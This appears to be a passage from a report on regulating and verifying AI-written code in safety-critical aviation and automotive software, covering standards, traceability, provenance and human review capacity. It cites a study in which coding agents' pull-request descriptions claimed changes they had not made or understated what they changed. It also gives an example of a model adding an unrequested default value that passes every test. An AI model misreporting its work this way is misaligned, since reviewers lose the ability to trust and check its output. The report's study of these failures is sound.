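EASA also publishes detailed guidance in its AI Concept Paper, which applicants and the agency use while there are no final rules. Issue 2 appeared in March 2024, and EASA released a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation with little or no human intervention). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's document page lists the issue as proposed.

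The tools covered in the earlier issues are those used to make AI. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that applicants must identify the hardware and software they use to train a neural network. If applicants want credit for the training process, they must also qualify that environment. The engineers say EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the trained network.

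### ED-324/ARP6983 and the Level C limit

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. As of August 2025, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, a second was due in March 2026, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, gave a later planned date, the end of the year (ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*).

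The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also applies only up to Level C, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Similarly, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only applications with no AI parts at Levels A or B.

A language model may still write Level A code under this limit if the team can meet the Level A objectives. The limit exists because engineers cannot trace a neural network's parameters to requirements or usefully measure its structural coverage. They can do both with source code, including generated code. SAE International and EUROCAE leave software without machine learning under DO-178C, and the spoiler routine would be such software even if a language model wrote it.

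### The FAA: companies answer for the result

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its position in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap is a strategy document and creates no new requirements, but it covers AI as a development tool more fully than EASA's paper does.

The FAA concedes that its existing regulations and guidance were not written with AI in mind, but considers them general enough to apply anyway. It warns that AI-generated content can be misleading or entirely false, or may include copyrighted material. Companies remain responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created," so a manufacturer could not excuse a faulty requirement or a useless test by pointing out that a language model had written it.

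The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this makes it unclear who is responsible. The warning is about onboard systems, and the FAA insists, for example, that AI cannot be a copilot. The same confusion could arise in development if a company's records named a language model as a document's reviewer. The model cannot be responsible for the review, so someone in the company would still have to be.

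Despite these warnings, the FAA makes research into using language models for software development, testing and requirements traceability a high priority, second only to the analysis of safety data. It argues that people already make mistakes in these activities, and that a language model trained on the relevant standards might do them with more assurance than people working by hand. One research topic is generating test plans and test data from clearly defined requirements. The FAA thinks a single AI system might eventually read all the material on an aircraft, which no engineer can do, and find gaps in the compliance reports.

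The FAA offers no measurements to support this hope. The comparison with human error is fair, but settling it requires giving people and language models the same task and counting the mistakes that remain after the usual reviews, not just showing that people make mistakes. The FAA expected research on AI for safety to take three to six years to demonstrate feasibility, which would be 2027 to 2030 if counted from 2024.

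### Planned FAA guidance

The roadmap also announced two documents that would have been useful to companies already using language models. The FAA planned to have drafts of both by the end of 2024.

The first was a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a path to certification early. It was to cover AI in aircraft systems and AI used "in the development of documents". Requirements, test procedures and review records are all documents, so a broad reading would cover much of the V-model. The other was a memo of considerations for AI "Used in the Development of Airborne Systems and Equipment". The FAA listed it among its plans for AI in the aircraft, so it may not have been guidance on development tools, even though that wording suggests it was.

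The FAA does not appear to have issued either one. In late September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, tells applicants to contact the agency if they plan to include AI or machine learning in a design. It puts the subject in a category for issues that have no standards or guidance yet. That entry concerns AI in the product and does not address whether a company should report its use of a coding assistant.

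The FAA has been more definite with its own staff. Its interim notice, *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services*, forbade employees to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice did not apply to manufacturers, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026. But the rule resembles NVIDIA's ban on using its reviewer's findings as sole evidence, and an applicant could reasonably expect FAA staff to look for a similar restriction.

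The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects rather than set general rules. The FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on the evidence for a new technology, and that paper can later inform guidance for everyone. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a Level D function so that a mistake would do little harm while it and the FAA worked out what evidence they needed.

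Starting at a low assurance level works less well for generated code because DO-178C requires source code reviews and structural coverage only at Level C and above. A Level D project could show that a language model produces working software, but the team would not have to do the checks that a Level A project depends on. The FAA would learn more from a trial at Level C, or from a Level D project that voluntarily did the Level A reviews and recorded the errors found.

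### ISO and IEC: tools are in scope

Outside aviation, the most relevant work is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually known as TR 5469, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. A language model that writes code for a railway signal belongs in the third category. TR 5469 also grades uses of AI by their final effect on the system and combines this grade with the class of AI technology to give a rough picture of the risk.

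In TR 5469, ISO/IEC acknowledges that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. This is poor evidence that the standards prohibit AI-written code, because the statement comes from a chapter on AI within safety-related systems. However, many of the problems the report lists also apply to AI-written code. It lists unpredictable behaviour and the lack of a specification written in advance as obstacles to verification, and these are also two of the main obstacles to qualifying a language model.

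The successor to TR 5469 is a series called TS 22440, which experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing. It may carry more weight than the report because a technical specification can contain requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British member of ISO and IEC, describes the guidance part as covering the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. TR 5469 mentioned only design and development, so the new series should also apply to a language model that writes tests or reviews code. BSI gives the same scope for a companion part containing examples.

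BSI describes the purpose more narrowly than that scope, addressing people who build AI into safety functions and focusing on how those functions behave in complex situations. Development tools could take up only a small part of the text. The most promising part is an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which ELISA highlights in its slides. TS 22440 was still a draft in June 2026, so the annex could change, and a company that followed it now would be taking a risk.

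Two other documents are easy to confuse with this work. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI safety in road vehicles. The planned third edition of IEC 61508 changes the requirements for offline tools in general. Its new confidence levels apply equally to compilers, but they could matter a great deal to anyone using a language model.

### MISRA: no allowance for AI

The MISRA C guidelines are voluntary, but companies adopt them to meet the safety standards and often require their suppliers to follow them. The 2025 edition distinguishes AI-written code from autocode, which is code generated by tools such as Simulink. *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025) explains that MISRA has long made allowances for autocode. A project may treat certain advisory rules as "disapplied" for such code, which means it need not check them. Code from a language model gets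 no such allowance and must meet the same rules as handwritten code.

Rozenau reports that MISRA's reason for the distinction is the lack of deterministic guarantees. The distinction also makes sense because engineers who use Simulink normally read and change the diagram, so it matters less whether the C code is easy to follow. With a language model there may be no diagram, so the reviewer has to understand the C code itself.

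According to Rozenau, AI-written code also requires static analysis, peer review and unit tests. Rozenau works for Parasoft, which sells tools for static analysis and unit testing, but the advice is sound and the main safety standards already expect these checks.

The 2025 edition also affects how to read the violation counts in earlier studies. The rule that a function should have a single exit, which accounted for just over half of the violations Öztop found in the message encoders, is now optional. But converting numbers to memory addresses now breaks a required rule instead of an advisory one, so if a language model writes such a conversion to reach a hardware register, an engineer has to record a formal justification.

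### What applicants cannot know in advance

The table gives the latest known status of each document and its bearing on AI as a development tool.

| Document | Status | Weight | AI as a development tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA discussion paper | September 2026 | For discussion only | Qualify the tool unless someone fully and independently verifies its output |
| NPA 2025-07 | Consultation opened November 2025 | Proposed rules | Concerns AI in operation; leaves generative AI for later |
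| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Proposed June 2026 | Draft guidance | Extends guidance on AI in operation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Publication planned for end of 2026 | Draft industry standard | Leaves software without machine learning under DO-178C |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Strategy | The company is responsible however it produced the work |
| TR 5469 | January 2024 | Informative report | Includes AI used for design and development |
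| TS 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | Draft specification | Adds verification; has an annex on tool qualification |
| MISRA C:2025 | Published 2025 | Voluntary guidelines | Same rules as for handwritten code |

EASA, the FAA and MISRA agree on the main point, which is that a company may use a language model but has to show that the resulting work meets the existing requirements. None of them asks for less evidence because a person wrote the prompt.

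The agreement is less help with a real certification plan. Suppose a company wants a language model to write the spoiler routine and its unit tests, one engineer to review both, and a second language model to check the trace links. The company knows it must meet the Level A objectives, but not whether the authority will count the engineer's review as independent or accept the second model's report if that model hasn't been qualified as a tool. It also doesn't know whether switching to a new version of the language model halfway through would mean repeating earlier work.

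It is also unclear which uses of AI a company should disclose. The FAA said in 2024 that it wanted to hear about AI early, but a company cannot tell whether this includes an engineer asking a chatbot to reword one requirement. Reporting every use may raise questions that nobody can yet answer, but a company that reports none may have to reconstruct years of work when an assessor asks which parts a language model wrote.

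It makes sense to consult regulators before the work begins. EASA's paper recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges between authorities and applicants, and the FAA encourages companies to involve it early in product development. Each answer applies to one project and one authority, and a competitor or a foreign regulator may never see it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as writing the standards first and the FAA as starting from applications. If that difference extends to development tools, a manufacturer that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to resolve the same question separately with each regulator.

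## Can generated code be traced to its requirements and its origin?

In safety standards, traceability of code means being able to identify the requirement that each piece of code implements. An assessor may also ask about the code's origin, including which parts a language model wrote. A team may have records of only one of these. It might know which language model wrote a line, and when, but not why the program needs that line. Or it might have linked every line to a requirement without recording who or what wrote it.

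### A function and its links

This section's example is a C function that must reject engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 rpm. The function is a simplified version of one from the AUMOVIO study, and the document numbers are invented.

| Item | Content | Linked upward to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-3 | Engine control shall not act on an implausible engine speed | Safety analysis |
| Software requirement SR-12 | The software shall reject any engine speed below 800 or above 6,000 rpm | SYS-3 |
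| Unit design UD-12 | Return true and pass on the reading if it is from 800 to 6,000 rpm inclusive; otherwise return false | SR-12 |
| Function `accept_speed` | The code below | UD-12 |
| Tests T1 to T4 | 799 gives false, 800 true, 6,000 true, 6,001 false | UD-12 |

```
/* Implements UD-12 */
bool accept_speed(uint16_t rpm, uint16_t *speed)
{
    bool valid = (rpm >= 800U) && (rpm <= 6000U);

    if (valid)
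    {
        *speed = rpm;
    }
    return valid;
}
```

If the engine's designers raise the upper limit to 6,500 rpm, an engineer can follow the links down from SR-12 to the one line of code and the two tests that have to change.

### An unrequested default value

Now suppose the language model adds a few lines before the return statement:

```
    else
    {
        *speed = 800U;
    }
```

When the function rejects a reading, it now also reports a speed of 800 rpm. Nobody asked for this seemingly prudent addition. If the sensor wire breaks while the engine is turning at 5,000 rpm and the reading drops to zero, the function correctly returns false. But any part of the program that ignores the return value will use 800 rpm, a normal idling speed, and might add fuel to stop the engine from stalling.

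The usual checks miss the addition. All four tests still pass because they check only the return value. Structural coverage analysis would probably have revealed the leftover maintenance branch in the spoiler routine, but here coverage stays complete because T1 and T4 execute the new line. Scripts that check links, like those in the Spec Kit extension, would also report no errors, because the function is still linked to UD-12.

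To find the default value, a reviewer has to check whether UD-12 calls for each statement, rather than trace only the function as a whole. UD-12 doesn't mention a replacement value. The team can then keep the behaviour or remove it.

To keep the default, the team writes a derived requirement, for instance that the software shall report 800 rpm after rejecting a reading, and sends it to the safety assessors, who may prefer the last valid speed or a shutdown. The behavior they choose needs its own tests. If the team decides that the default is an unintended function, it deletes the lines that implement it and adds a test to check that a rejected reading leaves the stored speed unchanged. This behavior should also be written into UD-12, since the original code also relied on an unwritten assumption about what happens to the old value.

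Some additions satisfy a coding rule rather than a requirement. For example, the generated code might check that the address `speed` is not null before using it, as the generated functions in the AUMOVIO study usually did. The team can trace that check to its coding standard, but someone still has to decide what the function should do if the address is null.

### Links that language models write for their own code

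A language model can write a trace link, such as the comment "Implements UD-12", above every function. Such comments help people navigate the code, and AUMOVIO's pipeline relied on similar ones written by its engineers. But when the model also wrote the code, its comment is weak evidence that the code implements UD-12, because the code and the comment depend on the same reading of the requirement. If the model had misread 6,000 as 60,000 in the requirement, it would have written the same comment.

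*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined how accurately five AI coding agents described to reviewers the 23,247 changes they had submitted to open-source projects. An automatic score flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as badly mismatched with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate may be higher.

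The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22.0% understated the scope of the change. Understatement is more worrying for the engine-speed function, because a reviewer relying on such a description would not know to look for a default value.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes, with similarity scores slightly above those for human developers (0.936 against 0.929 on one measure). However, omitting one `else` branch from a long description would barely change such a score.

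### Linked items that disagree

Even a link written by an engineer shows only that someone connected two items. *Automotive SPICE PAM v40* (2023), published by VDA QMC, the quality centre of the German car industry association, is part of a scheme for assessing how car makers and their suppliers develop software. It requires both traceability and consistency, and notes that links do not necessarily make the linked information consistent. The note appears at almost every step from software requirements to integration testing.

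The April 2026 preview of version 4.1 of VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) keeps the note. It also makes consistency between source code and detailed design a separate outcome, where version 4.0 combined it with two others. This should make assessors less likely to miss poor links to the code when the links between documents are good.

Dammé, in *Link Coverage 100%, ASPICE Assessment Still at Risk*, gives an example of a requirement that a system enter safe mode within 100 milliseconds, linked to a test that allows 500. A report on link coverage would count the pair as complete. Dammé, an engineer at the software company itemis, proposes that a language model answer five yes-or-no questions about each linked pair:

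- Do the two items concern the same function?
- Does the second address exactly this item and not a similar one?
- Do the names match?
- Does the second cover everything in the first?
- Do any values or behaviours conflict?

A script then turns the answers into findings for an engineer to examine. This split makes the findings easier to check, but Dammé gives no figures for how often the answers are right.

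The questions would also miss the default value, which UD-12 doesn't call for, because the function covers everything in UD-12 and contradicts none of it. Dammé says assessors look for unrequested functions in code, so it would make sense to add a sixth question: does the first item call for everything in the second?

### How well language models check links: TVR

Precision and recall are the usual measures of how well a tool finds links. Precision is the share of its proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that it finds. A tool that proposed every possible link would have perfect recall but very low precision.

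Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, used data from a car industry partner to test a method for checking existing links between requirements. The links connected 1,320 high-level requirements to 48 more detailed ones, all about the fault codes that a car stores when, for example, an expected message fails to arrive. The researchers checked all 2,132 links by hand, guided by the company's engineers, and found that 219, about one in ten, were already invalid before any language model was involved.

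For each link, TVR retrieves the three valid and three invalid examples most similar to it from previously checked pairs. It includes these in a prompt for a language model to judge whether the detailed requirement covers the message or signal named in the high-level one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, TVR was right 98.87% of the time.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a tool that approved every link would be right about 90% of the time. Claude 2, with a plain prompt and no examples, reached 90.57% accuracy while catching only 2.45% of the invalid links. TVR caught 93.14% of them, and 95% of the links it rejected were invalid. When the researchers withheld all examples worded in the same style as the link under test, TVR caught only 74.88% of the invalid links.

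Suppose a large project's archive contains 10,000 links, of which the same share, about 1,027, are invalid. TVR would catch about 957 of these and miss 70. It would also reject about 50 valid links, which an engineer could restore after a second look. If the wording were unfamiliar, TVR would miss about 258 invalid links. Either result would be considerably better than never rechecking the archive, but a team could not claim that all the remaining links were valid.

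TVR's check is also narrow, because TVR prompts the language model to consider only the message or signal and ignore the rest of the requirement. If one requirement limited engine speed to 6,000 rpm and the other to 60,000, TVR could correctly report that both concern the same signal without flagging the contradiction.

The researchers also used TVR to look for missing links. Three simple filters reduced tens of thousands of possible pairs to 1,919, and TVR proposed links for 502 of them. People confirmed 85.5% of these. The other 73 were wrong because the language model had confused the condition that activates a check with the message being checked. Recall isn't reported for this task, so the study doesn't show how many missing links TVR failed to find.

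### How well language models find links: Alstom and drone software

Engineers at the train maker Alstom tried a similar idea on railway signalling projects. In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues gave a language model one requirement and one test at a time and asked whether the test covered the requirement fully, partly or not at all. They compared its answers with tables that people had validated in past projects. The first project had 66 requirements and 34 tests, which made 2,244 pairs, and 178 of these were true links.

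Mariotti and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times. The language model found between 63 and 73 of the 178 links in each run, an average recall of 37%. Its average precision was 42%, so more than half of the links it proposed were not in the table.

The paper presents these results more favourably. It sets precision and recall aside because most pairs are not links, and instead reports that missed links made up only about 5% of all pairs. A tool that found no links would score 7.9% on that measure, which also looks low, and its accuracy would be 92%, slightly better than the language model's 91%.

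A longer prompt with definitions and examples raised recall to 60%, but halved precision to 21% and took about four times as long. Results on four other projects were mostly better, with recall ranging from 57% to 76% and precision from 25% to 80%. Some of the links counted as false may be real ones that the original reviewers missed. The errors in TVR's archive make this plausible, but Mariotti and colleagues do not report checking for it.

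Unlike those two studies, *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) linked requirements to source code, in three software projects. It did so because AI-written code usually comes without explicit trace links. Older tools first search for files whose wording resembles the requirement, so they miss files that use different terms. In one example, a requirement about a tourist's feedback on a site involved six files, but such tools could find only the two with similar vocabulary.

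Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 the entire code of each project and told it to accept false links rather than miss true ones. In a second method, one AI agent argued for each link, another argued against it and a third decided. The project closest to safety-critical work was Dronology, a drone project with 393 true links between requirements and files.

The table applies the measured rates to a project that should have 10,000 links:

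| Method | Recall | Precision | True links missed | False links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom's first project, short prompt | 37% | 42% | 6,300 | 5,100 |
| Alstom's first project, prompt with examples | 60% | 21% | 4,000 | 22,400 |
| Dronology, GPT-5 with all the code | 70% | 18% | 3,000 | 31,200 |
| Dronology, debating agents | 50% | 26% | 5,000 | 14,100 |

In practice, there could be even more false links, because possible pairs increase faster than true links as a project grows. Newer language models would probably do better, but even a model with 99% recall would miss 100 of 10,000 true links.

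These tools can still save work. On Dronology, an engineer using GPT-5's proposals would check 1,499 pairs instead of 10,488 and recover 70% of the links. Which kind of error is worse depends on how the team uses the proposals. If engineers are looking for gaps in an existing table, a missed link is more serious, as Mariotti and colleagues argue. But if they copy the proposals into the table unchecked, false links are worse, because SR-12 could then appear to have a test when it has none.

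The links in the drone project also connect requirements to whole files, so even a perfect tool would link SR-12 to the file containing `accept_speed` whether or not the code included the default value. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building requirement links into the structure of the code so that nobody has to recover them later. This would help with missing links, but people would still have to check that the code does what the linked requirement says and nothing else.

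### What a provenance record should hold

Unlike these links, a provenance record shows where the code came from. *PromptMark* (2026) compares it to a chain of custody that covers the code's origin, authorship and later changes.

The team has to record the code's origin as the work happens, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble separating AI-written code from their own once the two were mixed, and one wanted to see which prompts had produced which sections.

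In *AI & ASPICE*, Freitas and Pullabhotla (2025), two AUMOVIO consultants, recommend recording the tool, its version and configuration, the prompts, the input data, the people who started and reviewed the work, and timestamps. The table applies their list to the engine-speed function and adds the unedited output, the human edits and the checks.

| Item | Example entry | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
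| Language model and settings | Exact version, configuration and degree of randomness | Finding all code from a version with a known weakness |
| Prompt | The full instruction, including any standing instructions | Seeing whether the engineer asked for a default value |
| Context | UD-12, revision 3; coding rules, revision 7 | Finding code based on an outdated requirement |
| Unedited output | The function with the `else` branch | Separating the language model's work from later changes |
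| Human edits | Engineer removed the `else` branch, with the reason | Showing who made the decision and why |
| Tools and checks | Compiler and rule checker versions, test results | Repeating the checks on the stored code |
| People, times and status | Who prompted, who reviewed, when, and what they approved | Establishing responsibility and finding unreviewed code |

Context is the easiest item to neglect because coding assistants often choose which files to include, so the engineer's prompt may be only a small part of what the language model received. Seres warns that a language model can lose track of important details in a very long context, and recommends selecting and verifying the material for each task. Reviewers can check the selected material only if the team has kept it.

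Provenance records are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose engineers find an unrequested default value in one function, and then in three others from the same language model. They can use the records to list every function that model wrote and search those first, instead of having to search the whole program.

Systems such as in-toto and SLSA already record who built or released a program and what it was built from. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that they do not capture the smaller steps of AI-assisted development. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's software components, to include the contributions of AI agents.

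A signature can show that nobody has altered a provenance record since it was signed, but not that the record was accurate. The software that sends the prompt and receives the answer should therefore write the record automatically. If the language model wrote the record, it could make the same kinds of mistakes that Gong and colleagues found in the descriptions of code changes.

### Reproducing code decades later

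Aircraft and trains often stay in service for decades, and their software needs maintenance throughout. Suppliers of online language models eventually withdraw old versions, so an engineer who has to change `accept_speed` in 2050 almost certainly won't be able to send the original prompt to the original model.

What the team can reproduce depends on what it has stored:

- It can retrieve the source code exactly if it has kept the file.
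- It can rebuild the executable if it has also kept the compiler and its settings, as DO-178C already expects.
- It can generate the source code again only if it has the same language model, the full prompt and context, the settings, and suitable software and hardware to run them.

A team that uses an open language model can archive the model, though keeping a computer that can run it until 2050 may be harder. With an online service, the team has to rely on the supplier to keep the model available. Even before a model is withdrawn, repeating a prompt may not give the same answer, as Alstom's ten runs showed.

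Researchers already have this problem after much shorter periods. To compare their method with an earlier tool built around GPT-4o, Banerjee and colleagues had to rewrite the tool to use a newer language model. They also could not compare their drone results fairly with the original ones, because the original dataset was unavailable and the public version had a different number of requirements.

Freitas and Pullabhotla say that companies should treat the AI system, its configuration and its inputs as part of the work product, so they can regenerate the output. If the output cannot be regenerated, Freitas and Pullabhotla would at least want evidence that the process was controlled. They do not accept free text from a chatbot as stable evidence if nobody saved it or can reproduce it.

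Arguably, only the stored code has to be reproducible. Nobody expects a programmer to write the same function again 30 years later, and the reviews and tests apply to the stored version. A team that regenerated `accept_speed` and got different code would gain nothing, because it would have to verify the new version from the beginning.

This reply is convincing for code the team has fully verified. Requiring that the same code can be regenerated from its prompt would exclude most language models without making the stored function any safer. The team still needs the provenance record to investigate problems.

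The reply is weaker when the language model's output is itself the evidence. Suppose a team used TVR to check 10,000 links and relied on the result without reviewing every link. Five years later it changes 200 requirements and repeats the check with a newer language model, which rejects 150 links that the old one accepted. The changes may have invalidated some of those links, others may have been wrong all along, and the new model may be mistaken about some. If the team still has the old model, it can at least test whether the changes made the difference, but otherwise engineers have to examine the links. A team that plans to rely on such checks should therefore use a language model it can archive, or keep a set of links with known answers for testing each replacement.

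Storing the code is also not enough for maintenance if the reasons for it were only in a prompt. *Automotive SPICE 4.1* (Harman, 2026), a presentation by a member of the working group behind the scheme, advises against writing code first in series production without documenting the reasons for it. The group's new assessment guidelines, which VDA published in July 2026, were to include a chapter on AI-assisted tools. The engineer who wants to raise the limit in 2050 will need to know why it was 6,000 rpm, whether that figure came from the engine, the sensor or a guess, and what else depends on it. Those answers belong in the requirements and design documents, where people can find them without the language model or a record of the conversation.

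## Can human reviewers keep up with generated code?

To find something like the unrequested default value, a reviewer has to compare every statement with the design. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands largely on their own, can produce code much faster than anyone can read it this closely.

### What a code review must establish

Most software teams review code through pull requests, in which a developer proposes a change and a colleague approves it before it joins the shared code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an informal, lightweight process that also helps people share knowledge and discuss design. A colleague may approve a change because it looks sensible and passes its tests.

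Safety-critical reviews need stated criteria, such as those in NASA's standard for formal inspections (2013). The table applies them to the engine-speed function from the previous section.

| What inspectors check | Example |
|---|---|
| The code is accurate and complete with respect to the requirements | It rejects every speed below 800 or above 6,000 rpm |
| It implements the detailed design | It returns false for a rejected reading, as UD-12 specifies |
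| It meets the coding standard | It follows the project's MISRA C rules |
| It contains no latent errors, such as a buffer overflow | The address `speed` is always valid |
| It traces to the requirements and the design | UD-12 calls for every statement, including any `else` branch |
| Analysis tools have found no open problems | Someone has resolved or justified each warning |

NASA also required at least three inspectors, including a moderator and the author. Someone other than the author leads the group through the code, because authors tend to read what they meant to write. GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, now lists NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* as inactive, although NASA's online handbook refers to it for good practice.

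In NASA's scheme, the author attends the review, answers questions about the code and corrects its defects. Generated code has no author who can do this. The engineer who wrote the prompt can take on the role only after studying the code, and should then count as its author, not as an independent reviewer. Heander and colleagues note that in ordinary development the person reviewing generated code is often also its co-author.

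### Reviewer hours for one day's code

NASA's *Software Inspection, Peer Reviews, Inspections* recommends that four to six inspectors cover about 500 lines of source code in a two-hour meeting, or 250 lines an hour. In a database of more than 2,400 inspections, teams of that size found an average of 12 defects, compared with 7 for smaller and larger teams.

Inspectors also need time to prepare. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington teaching slide, gives rates of 125 statements an hour for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the review, with a total of about 40 person-hours for 500 statements.

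Figures for daily output come mostly from the coding tool Cursor. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median user generates about 700 lines a week with it, and a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. *Cursor's Data* (Hyrax, 2026) reports that average weekly output per developer rose from roughly 3,600 lines in January 2025 to 8,600 in May 2026. The table assumes a five-day week and one statement per line. It also includes the 100 lines a day that Hymel, who proposed V-Bounce, assumed for an engineer.

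| Who produces the code | Lines a day | Meeting time | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, on Hymel's assumption | 100 | 24 minutes | 8 |
| Median Cursor user | 140 | 34 minutes | 11 |
| Average developer in Cursor's data, May 2026 | 1,720 | 6.9 hours | 138 |
| Cursor user at the 90th percentile | 1,800 | 7.2 hours | 144 |

Inspecting an engineer's daily output takes about as much labour as producing it. Inspecting the heavy Cursor user's output would take 18 people working full time.

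This estimate is rough, because most of these users presumably write ordinary software and may delete much of what they generate. The inspection rates are also old, and static analysers now do some of the checking. But even if better tools tripled the rate, inspecting one heavy user's code would still take six full-time inspectors.

Few developers spend that much time on review. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of about three hours a week on it. At 250 lines an hour, this would cover 750 lines, roughly the median Cursor user's weekly output and a twelfth of the heavy user's. Of those surveyed, 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less.

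### What reviewers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Still, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

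Sixty-five of the respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They were more likely than the other respondents to skip close review when approving six of the survey's seven types of agent action, including running privileged commands and changing production configurations. However, approving an action is different from approving code, and "operational harm" could include a failed web service. The survey does not show whether these 65 people read code less carefully or whether any worked under a standard such as DO-178C. Still, the result counts against assuming that people who work on critical systems will supervise agents more strictly.

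In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found much more caution. They asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
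| Would approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change until any remaining uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The two surveys' findings are compatible if reviewers hold AI-written code to stricter standards but lack the time to apply them. Reasoning through every critical case is slow, and many of Wu's respondents admitted to taking shortcuts. Both surveys rely on self-reports. Rahman and colleagues asked participants about their country, experience and exposure to AI-written changes but not their industry, so we cannot tell how many worked on safety-critical software.

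Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners to design a better review tool. The products the practitioners listed were mostly cloud services, business applications and developer tools, and none was described as safety-critical. When the practitioners voted on which problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. A coding agent presents all its code with the same confidence, so reviewers cannot tell which parts need the most attention.

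The design has three levels. A reviewer starts with an overview of the change, then looks at the risk in each file, then reads the code in small, self-contained pieces. The tool rates a change as riskier if it affects lines that people have rarely altered. An AI "judge" also marks possible problems in red, yellow or green.

In a follow-up survey, 43 developers watched an animated demonstration and gave the three levels average scores between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5. Although 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort, none had used it to review code. In a safety-critical project, such a tool could show reviewers where to spend extra time. They would still have to review the parts marked green, and the change history would be little help with a completely new function.

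### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct functions in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and close reading still takes the same effort but rarely finds a fault. Wu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures.

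Generated code may also lack the usual signs of a mistake. A person who misunderstands a problem often writes clumsy or inconsistent code, but a language model can write tidy, well-commented code that does the wrong thing. In Wu's survey, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

People monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. In one survey, developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24), and the survey cannot show whether either caused the other.

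A better language model could therefore lead to worse software. Suppose a model writes 10,000 functions, 100 of them faulty, and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones, leaving 20. Its successor writes only 50 faulty functions in 10,000, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches half of them, leaving 25.

The experimental evidence is less clear than this argument. Rahman and colleagues summarise three relevant experiments:

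- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.
- Perry and colleagues gave programming tasks to 47 people. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.
- Tang and colleagues studied 28 students who checked and repaired generated code. Knowing that it came from a language model increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

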